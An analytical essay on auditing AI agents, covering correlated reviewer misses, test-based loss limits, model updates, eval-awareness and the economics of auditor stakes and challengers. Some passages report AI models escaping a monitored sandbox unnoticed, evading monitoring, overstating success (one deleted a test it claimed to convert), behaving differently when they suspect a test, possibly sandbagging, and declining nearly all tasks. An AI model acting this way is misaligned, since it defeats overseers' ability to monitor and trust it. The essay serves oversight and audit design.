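If the auditor and another check each miss 10% of faults, both miss 1% when their misses are uncorrelated and 10% when they are perfectly correlated. In the second case, the auditor catches no faults that the other check missed.

To explain the correlation, the paper borrows a model of common-cause failure from reliability engineering. With probability *γ*, something the reviewers share makes all of them miss the fault. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability *q*. All *k* reviewers then miss it with probability

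*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*^*k*

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. If 90% of a 10% miss rate has a shared cause, *γ* is 9%, and the joint miss rate can't fall below 9% however many reviewers are built on that model. For comparison, the paper puts the joint miss rate of an agent and a single auditor on another vendor's model at 4.9%.

If the correlation between auditors is *ρ*, then *n* auditors are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, that number never exceeds two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of 0.44. Buying from different vendors therefore leaves much of the correlation in place.

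It is less certain that extra auditors stop helping altogether. The paper reports a replication by Taiko Toeda, which showed that the same pairwise data fit a model with no floor, in which some faults are harder to spot than others. In that model, nine reviewers jointly miss 0.94% of faults, compared with 4.64% in the common-cause model. Researchers would need to test panels of at least three reviewers on known faults to tell the two models apart.

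The paper estimates that a conventional internal audit finds and reports only 5.9% of the faults that it could in principle see. In this scenario, a company's audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. The paper assumes that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a shared cause, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of what the first one missed. It also assumes that the team reports 60% of what its agent catches, which reduces the 9.9% to 5.9%. Varying the shared-cause and reporting rates moves the result between 2.0% and 15.7%. At any of these rates, the audit finds none of the other two kinds of fault in the study, altered logs and covert coordination between the two agents, because an operator can rewrite the logs.

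These figures follow from chosen parameters and, according to the paper, should not be quoted as detection rates for real systems. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find, so a real audit could do much better. Comparisons between the figures are more informative. An outside firm using the same model family would report 8.9% in the worst case, while an internal team with an unrelated system and tamper-evident logs would report 51.6%.

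If the auditor notices only a fraction *d* of failures, *n* apparently clean tests put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/(*nd*) instead of 3/*n*. With a checker that catches 9.9% of leaks, 5,000 such tests are consistent with up to 60 leaks a day instead of six. If the checker catches 50.9%, the rate the paper assigns to a different vendor's model, the limit is 12 a day.

An auditor can measure *d* by planting known leaks among the test replies and counting how many the checker flags. The auditor should also count false alarms, since a checker that flags everything would get a perfect score. A simpler checker for leaked bank details is a short program that compares the recipient with the owner of the record. It shares no language model with the agent and would catch nearly all such leaks, though it would miss any other kind of mistake.

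### Budgets set by the weakest score

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* uses a different method to set an agent's budget from test results. It scores the agent on obeying constraints when its instructions are compressed, resisting invented facts, and changing its position when an ethical argument calls for it. Each score qualifies the agent for a tier, and the lowest of the three tiers sets its budget. If several agents pass a task along, the lowest tier among them applies to them all.

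The rule is sensible where an attacker can choose which weakness to exploit. The paper instead justifies it by arguing that the dimensions are unrelated, so a good score on one is no evidence about the others. It also reports that robustness does not depend on a model's size, but that finding is based on nine models, too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship.

The paper has three theorems, and none of them turns a score into an expected loss. The first is that an agent's economic exposure, the sum of the penalties in its current contracts, never exceeds its tier's ceiling. This holds as long as the system refuses any contract that would take the agent over the ceiling, even if the scores are random. The theorem also doesn't limit the harm an agent can cause. If a contract has a penalty of $1,000 and the agent causes a loss of $20,000, only the $1,000 counts toward its exposure.

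The second theorem states that agents gain more by improving their weakest score than by becoming more capable. It assumes that there is demand for work at every tier, that higher tiers pay more, and that the number of qualified agents does not rise from one tier to the next. The proof also assigns no value to extra capability, although a more capable agent would presumably win more of the work within its tier. According to the paper, the incentive weakens if most of the demand is at the lowest tiers.

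The third theorem, that the economy's overall safety never falls as the economy grows, is false as stated. The paper measures safety by the average robustness of all agents, weighted by exposure. If one agent has a robustness of 0.9 and another joins with the same exposure and a robustness of 0.5, the average falls to 0.7. The proof shows only that the new agent contributes a positive amount, which isn't enough to keep an average from falling.

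This assumes that a program can verify whether each task met its terms, and that the scores are accurate. To make the scores accurate, the paper requires at least three judges with different architectures that agree neither too little nor too much. But judges that disagree about ordinary cases can still all miss the same unusual one. Nobody has yet tested the scheme in a working market, so an auditor could use the scores to decide which agents should have a smaller cap, but not to estimate how much they will lose.

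### Rare, large losses

Tests that find no failures let an auditor estimate an upper limit on how often failures occur, but not on how much each one costs. Suppose one leak in a thousand costs $1 million and the rest cost $500. The average is then about $1,500 per leak, three times what an auditor would expect if it assumed every leak cost $500. An auditor that had seen a hundred leaks would probably not have seen a $1 million one.

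The auditor can estimate rare losses more precisely by testing dangerous situations separately. Suppose the agent receives two fake invoices a day among thousands of genuine messages. In 5,000 typical messages, the auditor would see only a handful of fakes. If it tests 1,000 fake invoices instead and the agent rejects them all, the upper limit on the fraud's success rate is 0.3% per fake invoice, or about one success every 170 days. The auditor can then multiply that rate by the cost of a successful fraud.

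This works only as long as fraudsters behave as they did before. A fraudster who finds a message that works will send it again, so failures are neither independent nor rare. Success rates also vary widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested how often hidden instructions take over an agent within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the results ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open Nvidia model. Even the 2.3% covers only 15 attacks, so it can't serve as the annual risk for an agent whose attackers can try as often as they like. Against such attackers, capping the loss is much more useful than estimating how often it will happen.

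### Use that differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble the agent's actual work, including the software around the model, which determines what data and tools the agent has. In ShellBench, a November 2026 test of everyday tasks, Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded in 56% of attempts in one software environment and 38.1% in another. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the first environment and lost to it in the second. An auditor therefore has to test the model with the software that the developer will deploy.

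Testers also need to check whether the agent broke safety requirements, not just whether it finished the job. In ShellBench, 15.7% of attempts broke at least one safety requirement, as did about 10% of the attempts that produced a generally correct result. On one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases, the kind of mistake a purchasing agent's auditor would look for.

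Records of real use can help check whether an agent's test results are credible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of them and severe overstatement of success in another 2% or so. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them. An agent with a 2% failure rate would have practically no chance of passing all of 5,000 tests that resembled its real work, so a clean record would be evidence that the tests were too easy or that the checker missed failures.

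Repeating the same questions is a common and easy way to reach a large number of tests. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that agents that can solve a task often fail it on some runs, so some repetition is worthwhile. But runs of the same question are not independent tests, so the formula for counting independent opinions applies here too. If the auditor runs 500 questions ten times each and the runs of a question have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 tests are worth about 900 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 0.06% to 0.33%, or 33 leaks a day.

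### Model updates

A model update weakens test results, as it weakens a track record, because none of the tests were run on the new version. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which two versions of Anthropic's Fable model were given a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. This update was an improvement, but the auditor of an agent built on Fable 5.1 couldn't have known that beforehand.

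*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* handles updates by recording a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so that any change to them cancels the certification. This works for developers who run their own models, but most rent one over the internet and can't compute the fingerprint, so they depend on the provider to announce changes. The scheme also lowers every score gradually as the certification ages and adds audits at random times. The gradual lowering is too slow to reflect an overnight change in the model, but a random audit could catch it.

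An update can also weaken other layers that nobody has changed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A monitor that the auditor tested last year may therefore miss much more today.

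Because many agents rent the same model, one update can raise the failure rates of all of them on the same day. An auditor with 25 clients on that model could therefore have to cover losses for many of them at once. Bound's essay lists how to price this risk as an unsolved problem.

### Models that suspect a test

In 96% of runs in AISI's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, 5,000 clean tests may reveal little about how it behaves with real suppliers.

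A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't by itself determine whether the test makes it look safer or less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the test, although one would expect the opposite. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although the tests were only approximately matched to real cases.

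The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. The test measured whether they respected warnings. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they guessed this, compared with 22.8% of the runs where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. In those runs, ignoring a warning may have looked like the right answer. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, it made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions.

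In peralice's experiment, by contrast, mentioning a test did matter. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If an auditor's tests understated leaks by the same factor as that line reduced Fable 5.2's shortcuts, the upper limit of six a day should have been about 29. The factor could differ for another agent, and the OpenAI results suggest that the correction could even go the other way.

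A model could also underperform deliberately. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers this possible in tests of dangerous abilities. If an audit relies on the agent trying to break its own limits, an agent that holds back makes those limits look stronger than they are. An auditor can avoid this problem with checks that don't involve the agent, such as sending a $10,001 payment directly to the $10,000 spending contract. The contract will treat the payment the same way whatever the agent suspects.

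More realistic tests help only for a while. *How we measure alignment*, from OpenAI, reports that newer models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses and invented data, so a test that seemed real to one generation may not seem real to the next. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. Tests are therefore useful for choosing between two agents, but a certificate needs an absolute estimate of losses.

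The best evidence for such a figure is the agent's real work. If the auditor checks a random sample of 500 sent replies each day, it has 5,000 results in ten days, none of them from artificial questions that the agent might recognise. Any leaks it finds will already have happened, so the developer should start with few records and a low spending cap, and raise both only as clean results accumulate. The auditor has to restart the count after each model update.

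## How much the auditor must put at risk

Testing the purchasing agent thoroughly might cost its auditor $10,000. An auditor that signs without testing keeps that money, and if the spending cap turns out not to work, the certificate is false. With probability *q*, someone proves this while the stake is still locked. The auditor then forfeits its stake, *S*, and loses future income, *R*, as clients leave or pay less. If *G* is the cost of the skipped work, a false certificate changes the auditor's average income by

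*G* − *q*(*S* + *R*)

Cheating is therefore unprofitable when *q*(*S* + *R*) is greater than *G*. With $10,000 of skipped work and a *q* of 0.3, the auditor must stand to lose more than $33,333. If the agent's limit is $50,000, Bound's usual stake of 3% comes to $1,500, so *R* would have to exceed $31,833. The condition describes an auditor that acts alone, and a payment from the developer would add to *G*.

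The economist Gary Becker applied the same calculation to crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published 1968), an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. If only the product of the two matters, a government can catch half as many offenders and double the penalty without weakening deterrence. At the extreme, this favours tiny chances of enormous punishments. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* cites a model by James Mirrlees that leads to "burn them in oil" penalties, and contrasts it with the limits that fairness norms and constitutions place on real governments. An auditor's stake has a more practical limit, which is how much the auditor can afford.

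### Bonds and future fees

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, extended the calculation to people who enforce rules, such as police officers and auditors. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, derives the result. An official earns a wage *w* and can take a bribe *b*. With probability *p*, the government finds out, and the official has to take another job at the market wage *v*. Otherwise the official keeps both the bribe and the job. Honesty pays at least as well when

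*w* − *v* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If the bribe is $10,000 and *p* is 0.3, the job must pay $23,333 more than the market wage. The auditor has to risk $10,000 more than that, because an auditor caught skipping the tests still keeps the money saved, while an official who is caught loses the bribe.

Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job for the value of the premium, so that the official pays $23,333 on entry and earns it back by staying honest. The entry fee works like a stake. In this model, a large enough fee would let the government save almost all its spending on audits. Olken points out that a large fee would tempt the government to dismiss honest officials and sell their jobs again. Stakes create a similar temptation for anyone who receives a share of them.

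Audit firms already have something like a bond. An incumbent auditor knows its client's systems, so it can charge more than its costs and still undercut a newcomer. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) argues that these margins act as collateral, because a firm that signs a false report for one client may lose the others. A firm with many clients therefore has a larger *R*. But a firm that earns a large margin from one client also has a reason to keep that client happy, so the argument is strongest for firms with many clients of similar size.

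Future income deters misconduct only if somebody is checking. Olken describes a study of public hospitals in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky. After a crackdown on corruption began in 1996, the prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15%. Later, when monitoring was less intense, hospitals with better-paid procurement officers paid lower prices. The study found no clear effect of pay when monitoring was most intense, perhaps because even badly paid officers were careful then.

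Bound's design may weaken this kind of collateral. It relies on letting new auditors enter the market freely to prevent price fixing, but if competition drives fees down to costs, auditors have little future profit to lose.

### Auditors with little to lose

A court can order someone with $30,000 to pay $100,000, but it can't collect more than $30,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a person will treat the $100,000 penalty as if it were $30,000 and take too little care. An audit company with $5,000 will likewise treat a $33,333 penalty as $5,000. Depositing the stake in advance guarantees that the money is there, but the company still has only $5,000 to lose.

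*R* can disappear too. An auditor that plans to close next month has no future fees to lose, and the owners of a new firm can abandon its name. Bound's *Auditor Economics* makes a name harder to replace by requiring a newcomer to first complete a series of audits, for example ten, with an established auditor. But the established auditor stakes only half the usual amount on these audits.

The required sum also depends on what makes the auditor forfeit it. The $33,333 figure is for an untested certificate that is false, but the cap may work even if nobody tested it. Suppose 20% of untested certificates and 5% of carefully tested ones are false, and the chance *q* that a false certificate is exposed is 0.3. If the auditor loses the same amount for every exposed false certificate, testing lowers the chance of that loss from 6% to 1.5%. That reduction is worth $10,000 only if the loss is at least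 about $222,000. If auditors who tested carefully are exempt, testing removes the whole 6% chance, and a loss of about $167,000 is enough.

Shavell proved a general version of this result. People who pay only when they are negligent start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth than people who pay for every accident. Bound takes the entire stake for a demonstrably false claim and 50–100% of it for a negligent omission, so a careful auditor that signs a false statement in good faith can lose as much as a fraudulent one. Exempting careful auditors would make a small stake a stronger deterrent, but someone would have to judge how careful they had been.

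### Stakes under Bound's percentages

The table returns to the simpler case of a certificate that is certainly false, with $10,000 of skipped work and a $50,000 loss limit.

| Exposure probability | Amount the auditor must stand to lose | Share of the loss limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200,000 | 400% |
| 10% | $100,000 | 200% |
| 30% | $33,333 | 67% |
| 50% | $20,000 | 40% |
| 100% | $10,000 | 20% |

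Bound sets the stake at 1–5% of the loss limit for a C2 certificate and 3–10% for a C3, and uses 3% and 5% in its worked examples. Even if an auditor were certain to be caught, a $1,500 stake couldn't by itself deter it from skipping more than $1,500 of work. At 3%, the stake reaches $33,333 only when the loss limit is about $1.1 million. Bound also caps the stake at $100,000 for a C2 and $250,000 for a C3, however high the loss limit is.

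A percentage of the loss limit is a poor way to set the stake, because the auditor's temptation to skip testing depends on what the testing costs. An agent with a low limit can have complicated permissions that take weeks to check. The rule also lets an auditor stake less by certifying too low a limit. In the earlier example, an auditor that certifies the correct $50,000 stakes $1,500, while one that overlooks the finance agent's wallet and certifies $10,000 stakes $300. A better rule would divide the cost of a proper audit by a cautious estimate of *q* and subtract whatever else the auditor would lose. Bound could adopt such a rule without replacing its contracts, since its *Governance* lists bond percentages among the conventions that will have to change as the system grows.

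The auditor also loses its audit fee if a challenge succeeds, and this deters it more than losing the stake. Bound's model auditor has 20 C2 clients and 5 C3 clients and earns $3.7 million a year. If each client renews as soon as its certificate expires, the auditor signs about 180 certificates a year, for an average fee of roughly $20,000. The deterrence condition should therefore be *q*(*S* + *F* + *R*) > *G*, where *F* is the fee. An auditor with no future income to lose would have $21,500 at risk, including the $1,500 stake, and would still skip $10,000 of testing unless *q* was above 47%.

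### Bound's case that dishonest auditing can't pay

Bound's own projection for a dishonest auditor is as follows.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra revenue from shallow audits | +$2.5 million |
| Expected forfeitures in a year | −$1.17 million |
| Expected loss of reputation over three years | −$7 million |
| Total | −$5.67 million |

Without the last item, the auditor gains $1.33 million by cheating, so the conclusion depends on the $7 million, which Bound does not derive. An honest auditor makes a profit of $1.4 million a year, so even a firm certain to lose all its honest business for three years would lose only $4.2 million, less than Bound's expected figure. With $4.2 million instead of $7 million, cheating would still cost the auditor $2.87 million. If the chance of losing that business were only 30%, the auditor would roughly break even by cheating.

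The projected forfeitures also rest on the optimistic assumption that *q* is about one half. Bound estimates that an auditor with these clients needs $480,000 for stakes. Since each stake is locked for 60 to 90 days, this money can back between $1.9 million and $2.9 million of stakes in a year. A dishonest auditor would have to forfeit 40–60% of that to lose the projected $1.17 million.

A much lower *q* could still deter an established auditor from cheating on every client. If it signed 180 false certificates a year and each had a 2% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure would be 97%. An auditor that skips tests for only one client is more likely to get away with it, and whether it tries may depend on how its other clients would react. If one exposure destroyed three years of profit, a *q* of 0.24% would deter it from skipping $10,000 of work, even without a stake. If the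 exposure cost it only 2% of that profit, *q* would have to be about 12%. An auditor with one overturned certificate out of 180 might not lose many clients, especially if its competitors have similar records.

Bound's claim is therefore plausible for established auditors if clients punish them severely, but the stake adds almost nothing to its plausibility. A newcomer has little reputation to lose, so the stake and the fee have to be enough on their own, and at Bound's percentages they probably aren't.

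Bound also gives a condition for auditor honesty, but it omits *q*. It requires the present value of the stake to exceed the fee for signing without testing. Bound's own example fails this condition as written, because $1,500 is less than any plausible audit fee. The corresponding condition for challengers does include the probability of detection, as does the one in *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service where operators stake money on running AI models correctly. With $10,000 to gain and a 30% chance of a successful challenge, EigenAI's condition requires a stake of $23,333. This equals the premium for Becker and Stigler's official because both calculations assume that a cheat who is caught loses the gain.

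### Where the exposure probability comes from

If a checker examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a faulty one 80% of the time, the chance of catching a particular fault is 32%. Over three annual checks, it rises to 69%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this example to argue that detection deserves more attention than penalties. In the formula, doubling the detection rate has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but a higher detection rate deters even people who can't pay a larger penalty. The second and third annual checks come too late to affect an auditor's stake, because Bound returns it within about 90 days. A late discovery can still damage the auditor's reputation, so the detection probability is higher for *R* than for *S*.

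Some false claims are also more likely to be exposed than others. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for economies run by AI agents, estimates the chance of detection for each combination of check and attack. For one attack, manipulating the timing of work, the estimates range from about zero under the weakest check to more than 90% under the strongest. The paper then uses a weighted average of its estimates to set the stake. That stake is too small if cheats can choose the method least likely to be detected. A bot can spot an underfunded reserve in seconds, so no auditor would lie about that. A dishonest auditor would instead skip mapping the agent's permissions, because the map is expensive to make and hard for outsiders to check. If the map costs $6,000 and the chance of exposure, *q*, is 5%, the auditor must stand to lose $120,000.

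Examining something is also easier than proving an offence. Olken's experiment with road projects in Indonesian villages raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%. The share of spending that went missing on the main parts of the roads fell from about 28% to 19%. Auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork and breaches of procedure, which were not enough to convict anyone. Audited villages also hired more relatives of officials, which the auditors did not examine. An audit firm could likewise keep perfect records of the tests that others will check, and neglect its other tests.

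For loss certificates, most of *q* has to come from challengers. A challenger must risk a bond of at least $200 to win 30% of a $1,500 stake, or $450. That reward is enough for a bot that compares balances, but not for a specialist who spends three days looking for a gap between two agents' permissions. Bound's *Challenger Economics* estimates that a professional monitor will win 5 to 15 challenges a year, spend $50,000 to $100,000 on infrastructure, and take in $75,000 to $300,000. That revenue works out to $15,000 to $20,000 per successful challenge, which at a 30% share requires forfeited stakes of $50,000 to $67,000. At $450 each, 15 successful challenges would bring in $6,750.

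Challengers also rely on each other to do the monitoring. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for accountability in supply chains, notes that monitoring is expensive but only the first person to report a contradiction gets paid. Each monitor therefore does less than would be best for everyone. The design's guarantees take the detection rate as given, although it depends on the size of the reward. Detection also depends on the reward in Bound, where a larger stake deters cheating partly by making it more profitable for others to look for it.

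Bound predicts too few challengers while there are fewer than 50 certificates, and recommends lower bonds in that period to attract participants. The deterrence condition implies that bonds should be higher then, because *q* will be lowest when auditors have the least reputation to lose.

### The costs of a larger stake

Interest on a larger stake is relatively cheap. If an auditor borrows at 10% and earns 3.5% on the locked money, which is within Bound's range of 3–4%, a 74-day stake of $33,333 costs about $440, and one of $200,000, the amount needed at a *q* of 5%, costs about $2,600. A $20,000 fee would cover either. Raising the money is harder, because an auditor with 25 clients would need $5 million to stake $200,000 on each, and a new firm may be unable to borrow that much.

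Large stakes can therefore exclude competent auditors who aren't rich. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that requiring a minimum level of assets for risky activities in general discourages people who would cause more harm than benefit, but also shuts out some whose work is worthwhile.

The oil industry offers some evidence of how this works in practice. In 2001, Texas began requiring drilling firms to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a firm's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms produced less and caused much less environmental harm after the change. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. If auditing responded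 the same way, larger stakes would improve certificates and concentrate the market. Bound proposes that no auditor cover more than 20% of active certificates by value, so at least five firms would need to afford the stakes.

Honest auditors would also lose money to mistaken rulings. An auditor that signs 180 certificates a year and wrongly forfeits 1% of its stakes would lose an average of 1.8 stakes a year. At $33,333 each, that is about $60,000, a small part of its $1.4 million profit. The damage to its reputation could be far greater. Clients who know that rulings are unreliable may also start to ignore them, which would weaken the main deterrent.

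A larger stake can't compensate for unreliable rulings. Let *X* be everything the auditor loses when someone overturns a certificate, and *f* the chance that this happens to an honest one. Deterrence requires *X* to be at least *G*/*q*. An honest auditor that will accept an average loss of at most a share *ε* of its fee *F* requires *X* to be at most *εF*/*f*. Some value of *X* satisfies both only if

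*f*/*q* ≤ *εF*/*G*

and *X* no longer appears. With a $20,000 fee, $10,000 of tests and a tolerance of 5%, wrongful forfeitures must be at most a tenth as likely as deserved ones. If *q* is 0.3, *f* can be at most 3%.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proves the equivalent result for a market where strangers run AI models on their own graphics cards. In its example, workers accept losing 1% of their income to mistakes and a check catches 90% of the cheating it examines, so the check may wrongly flag at most 0.9% of honest jobs. A checker can repeat the job on identical hardware with suitable settings and compare the output word for word. Deciding whether an auditor missed a permission it should have found takes more judgement, so *f* is probably higher for audits.

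Auditors can protect themselves by promising less. A firm facing a $200,000 penalty may prefer to certify only the reserve instead of the whole agent. It could also decline clients with unusual agents, even safe ones. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme form of such caution in a model trained to write programs. The model earned 1 point for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for declining. It learned to decline 97.5% of the tasks in one test and all 400 in another. An audit firm would not go that far because it needs to keep its clients, but paying the full fee only for a full audit would help.

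### Forfeiting part of the stake or all of it

Taking only part of the stake limits the harm from wrongful rulings but may not deter repeated cheating. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies this problem in services that run AI models for customers. A provider can secretly use a cheaper model and save an amount *Δ* each round. The service checks with probability *c* and takes a share *α* of the provider's remaining stake if it finds cheating. The usual condition for a stake *S* to deter cheating is *cαS* ≥ *Δ*, the same as the auditor's condition without future income.

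If *α* is 20%, a stake of $100 loses $20 the first time, $16 the second and $12.80 the third, while the provider saves the same amount each round. A stake that only just deters the first offence is therefore too small for later ones. Shang and colleagues show that the expected penalty at the start must be at least

*Δ*(1 + *δcα*/(1 − *δ*))

where *δ* measures how much the provider values the next round, mainly through the chance that it will still be in business then. With a *δ* of 0.95, a 1% chance of a check and an *α* of 20%, the penalty must be only 3.8% larger than the usual condition suggests. With frequent checks, so that *cα* is 0.1, and a *δ* of 0.98, it must be almost six times as large. In their calculations for three services, including EigenAI, cheating raised a provider's profit by 1.5% to 8.2% even though each service met the usual condition.

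In simulations, taking the whole stake led to losses of 84–87% for every cheating strategy tested, but it also wiped out an honest provider's stake after a single mistaken check. The proposed alternative checks suspicious providers more often, takes a larger share of the stake from those with bad records, and keeps stakes at risk for a while after a provider asks to leave. With a base penalty of 20% of the stake, cheating and then leaving was no longer profitable on average, though the best steady cheating strategy still gained 2.9%. A base penalty of 30% eliminated that gain.

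The shrinking stake matters less for auditors. Under Bound, they lock up a new stake for each certificate, so losing half of one doesn't reduce the next unless the firm runs out of money. Leaving is still a problem, because an auditor about to close can sign several false certificates at once and wait to get its stakes back. Bound's 14-day grace period gives challengers little time to find the false certificates. Holding departing auditors' stakes for six months would cost honest firms some interest but make this fraud much riskier.

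### Checking some auditors more often

Newcomers can start with a small deposit if others check their work often enough. In Lin and Zhang's market, a worker's unpaid earnings serve as collateral for seven days. If cheating would gain the worker *G*, the collateral is *X*, and a check catches a cheat with probability *d*, then the share of jobs checked must be at least *G*/(*dX*). Halving the collateral therefore doubles the number of checks needed. Established workers need about 0.3 checks a day each, whether they complete 200 jobs or 20,000. A newcomer must pass 16 to 26 checks while building up its collateral, but its deposit is only about a ninth of the payment for one job.

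If the rule were applied to auditors, a second firm would repeat a random sample of their audits. Suppose the repeat audit catches 90% of false certificates. An established auditor with $200,000 to lose would need a repeat for 5.6% of its certificates. A newcomer with only a $1,500 stake and a $20,000 fee at risk would need one for 52%. If each repeat costs $10,000, that adds an average of about $560 per certificate for the established auditor and $5,200 for the newcomer. A merchant or developer would have to pay for the newcomer's checks, but a small firm could enter the market and prove itself.

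Repeating work to check it is much easier for computing services than for auditors. Repeating one job costs about as much as the job itself, usually a fraction of a cent, and a busy worker completes thousands a day. An auditor signs a few certificates a week, and each repeat audit takes days. The agent may also have changed since the first audit, so the second auditor would have to test a preserved copy.

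Another rule in Lin and Zhang's scheme would be cheaper to adopt because it needs no extra deposit. A worker caught cheating loses all its unpaid earnings, not just the payment for that job. If Bound's model auditor waits 44 to 74 days for each fee, it has roughly $450,000 to $750,000 in escrow at any time. Putting all of that at risk for each certificate would deter the auditor from skipping $10,000 of tests even if *q* were only 1–2%. But a single wrongful ruling would also cost the auditor the whole amount, so the rule would be reasonable only if rulings were very reliable.

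### When heavier penalties reduce checking

Penalties also affect how much checkers check, which the analysis so far has treated as fixed. If a heavy penalty makes cheating rare, checkers find less and may stop looking. Agarwal and colleagues analyse this as an inspection game between an AI model that solves problems (the solver) and another that decides whether to check its answers (the checker). Suppose the solver gains *Ω* from cheating, and a caught cheat ends up *D* worse off than an honest solver. In equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its own behaviour, the checker checks a share *Ω*/*D* of answers, which leaves the solver equally well off whether it cheats or not.

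Raising *D* from four times *Ω* to ten times *Ω* therefore reduces checking from 25% to 10%. The amount of cheating stays the same, because it depends only on the checker's payoffs. If the checker loses 1 point per check, gains 10 for catching a cheat and faces no penalty for false alarms, it is indifferent between checking and not checking when 10% of answers are dishonest, whatever the solver's penalty. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that only partly confirm it. Heavier punishment reduced inspection, but offenders responded to it more than the theory predicts.

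With loss certificates, the auditor is the one who might cheat, and the challenger is the one who checks. The paradox is weaker here because a larger penalty for the auditor also means a larger reward for the challenger. The table assumes that a check costs $1,000 and reveals any fault, that skipping tests saves $10,000, and that the auditor has only its stake to lose.

| Stake | Challenger's reward | Share of certificates checked | Share that are false |
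|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $450 | 0% | Up to 100% |
| $33,333 | $10,000 | 30% | 10% |
| $66,667 | $20,000 | 15% | 5% |

Doubling the stake from $33,333 halves the amount of checking, as in the inspection game, but also halves the share of false certificates. At a stake of $1,500, no challenger can make a profit even if every certificate is false. No stake reduces the share of false certificates to zero, because challengers who live on rewards need some to find. Bound states that dishonest auditing is unprofitable "once the ecosystem has active challengers", but does not mention that these challengers depend on some certificates being false.

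Paying for some checks regardless of what they find would keep auditors from assuming that nobody will check their work. EigenAI's design uses small random checks that carry no penalty for this purpose with operators. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a theoretical result by Rahman, in which deliberately arranged violations keep a monitor honest. A group of merchants could apply this to auditors by arranging for one audit in twenty to be of a test copy of an agent with its spending cap disabled. The merchants would know exactly what was wrong, so they could easily expose an auditor that signed for the cap without testing it. An auditor that skips its tests would then face a 5% risk of exposure on every certificate, even with no other challengers. For an established firm with $200,000 of future income to lose, that risk would cancel out the $10,000 saved by not testing, but a newcomer risking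 $21,500 would still gain by skipping the tests.

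## Deciding whether a certificate was false

Collateral deters an auditor from issuing false certificates only if someone can prove a certificate false while the collateral is still locked. How hard that is depends on what counts as false and who decides.

### Punishing a large loss or a false statement

Under the simplest rule, the auditor forfeits its stake whenever the agent loses more than the certified limit, so judges only have to add up the losses. Under the alternative, the auditor forfeits its stake only if a fact stated in the certificate was untrue when the auditor signed it. This is fairer, but someone has to work out what the agent was able to do weeks or months earlier.

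Suppose an auditor certifies a loss limit of $10,000 a day for the purchasing agent after confirming that it can't reach the finance agent. Three weeks later the developer connects the two, and a fraudster uses the connection to collect $40,000 on a fake invoice. Under the loss rule, the auditor forfeits its stake even though everything it signed was true. Under the fact rule, it should keep the stake, but the decision depends on when the developer made the connection, and the developer holds the records. The developer also has a reason to favor the challenger, because Bound refunds the developer's audit fee when a challenge succeeds.

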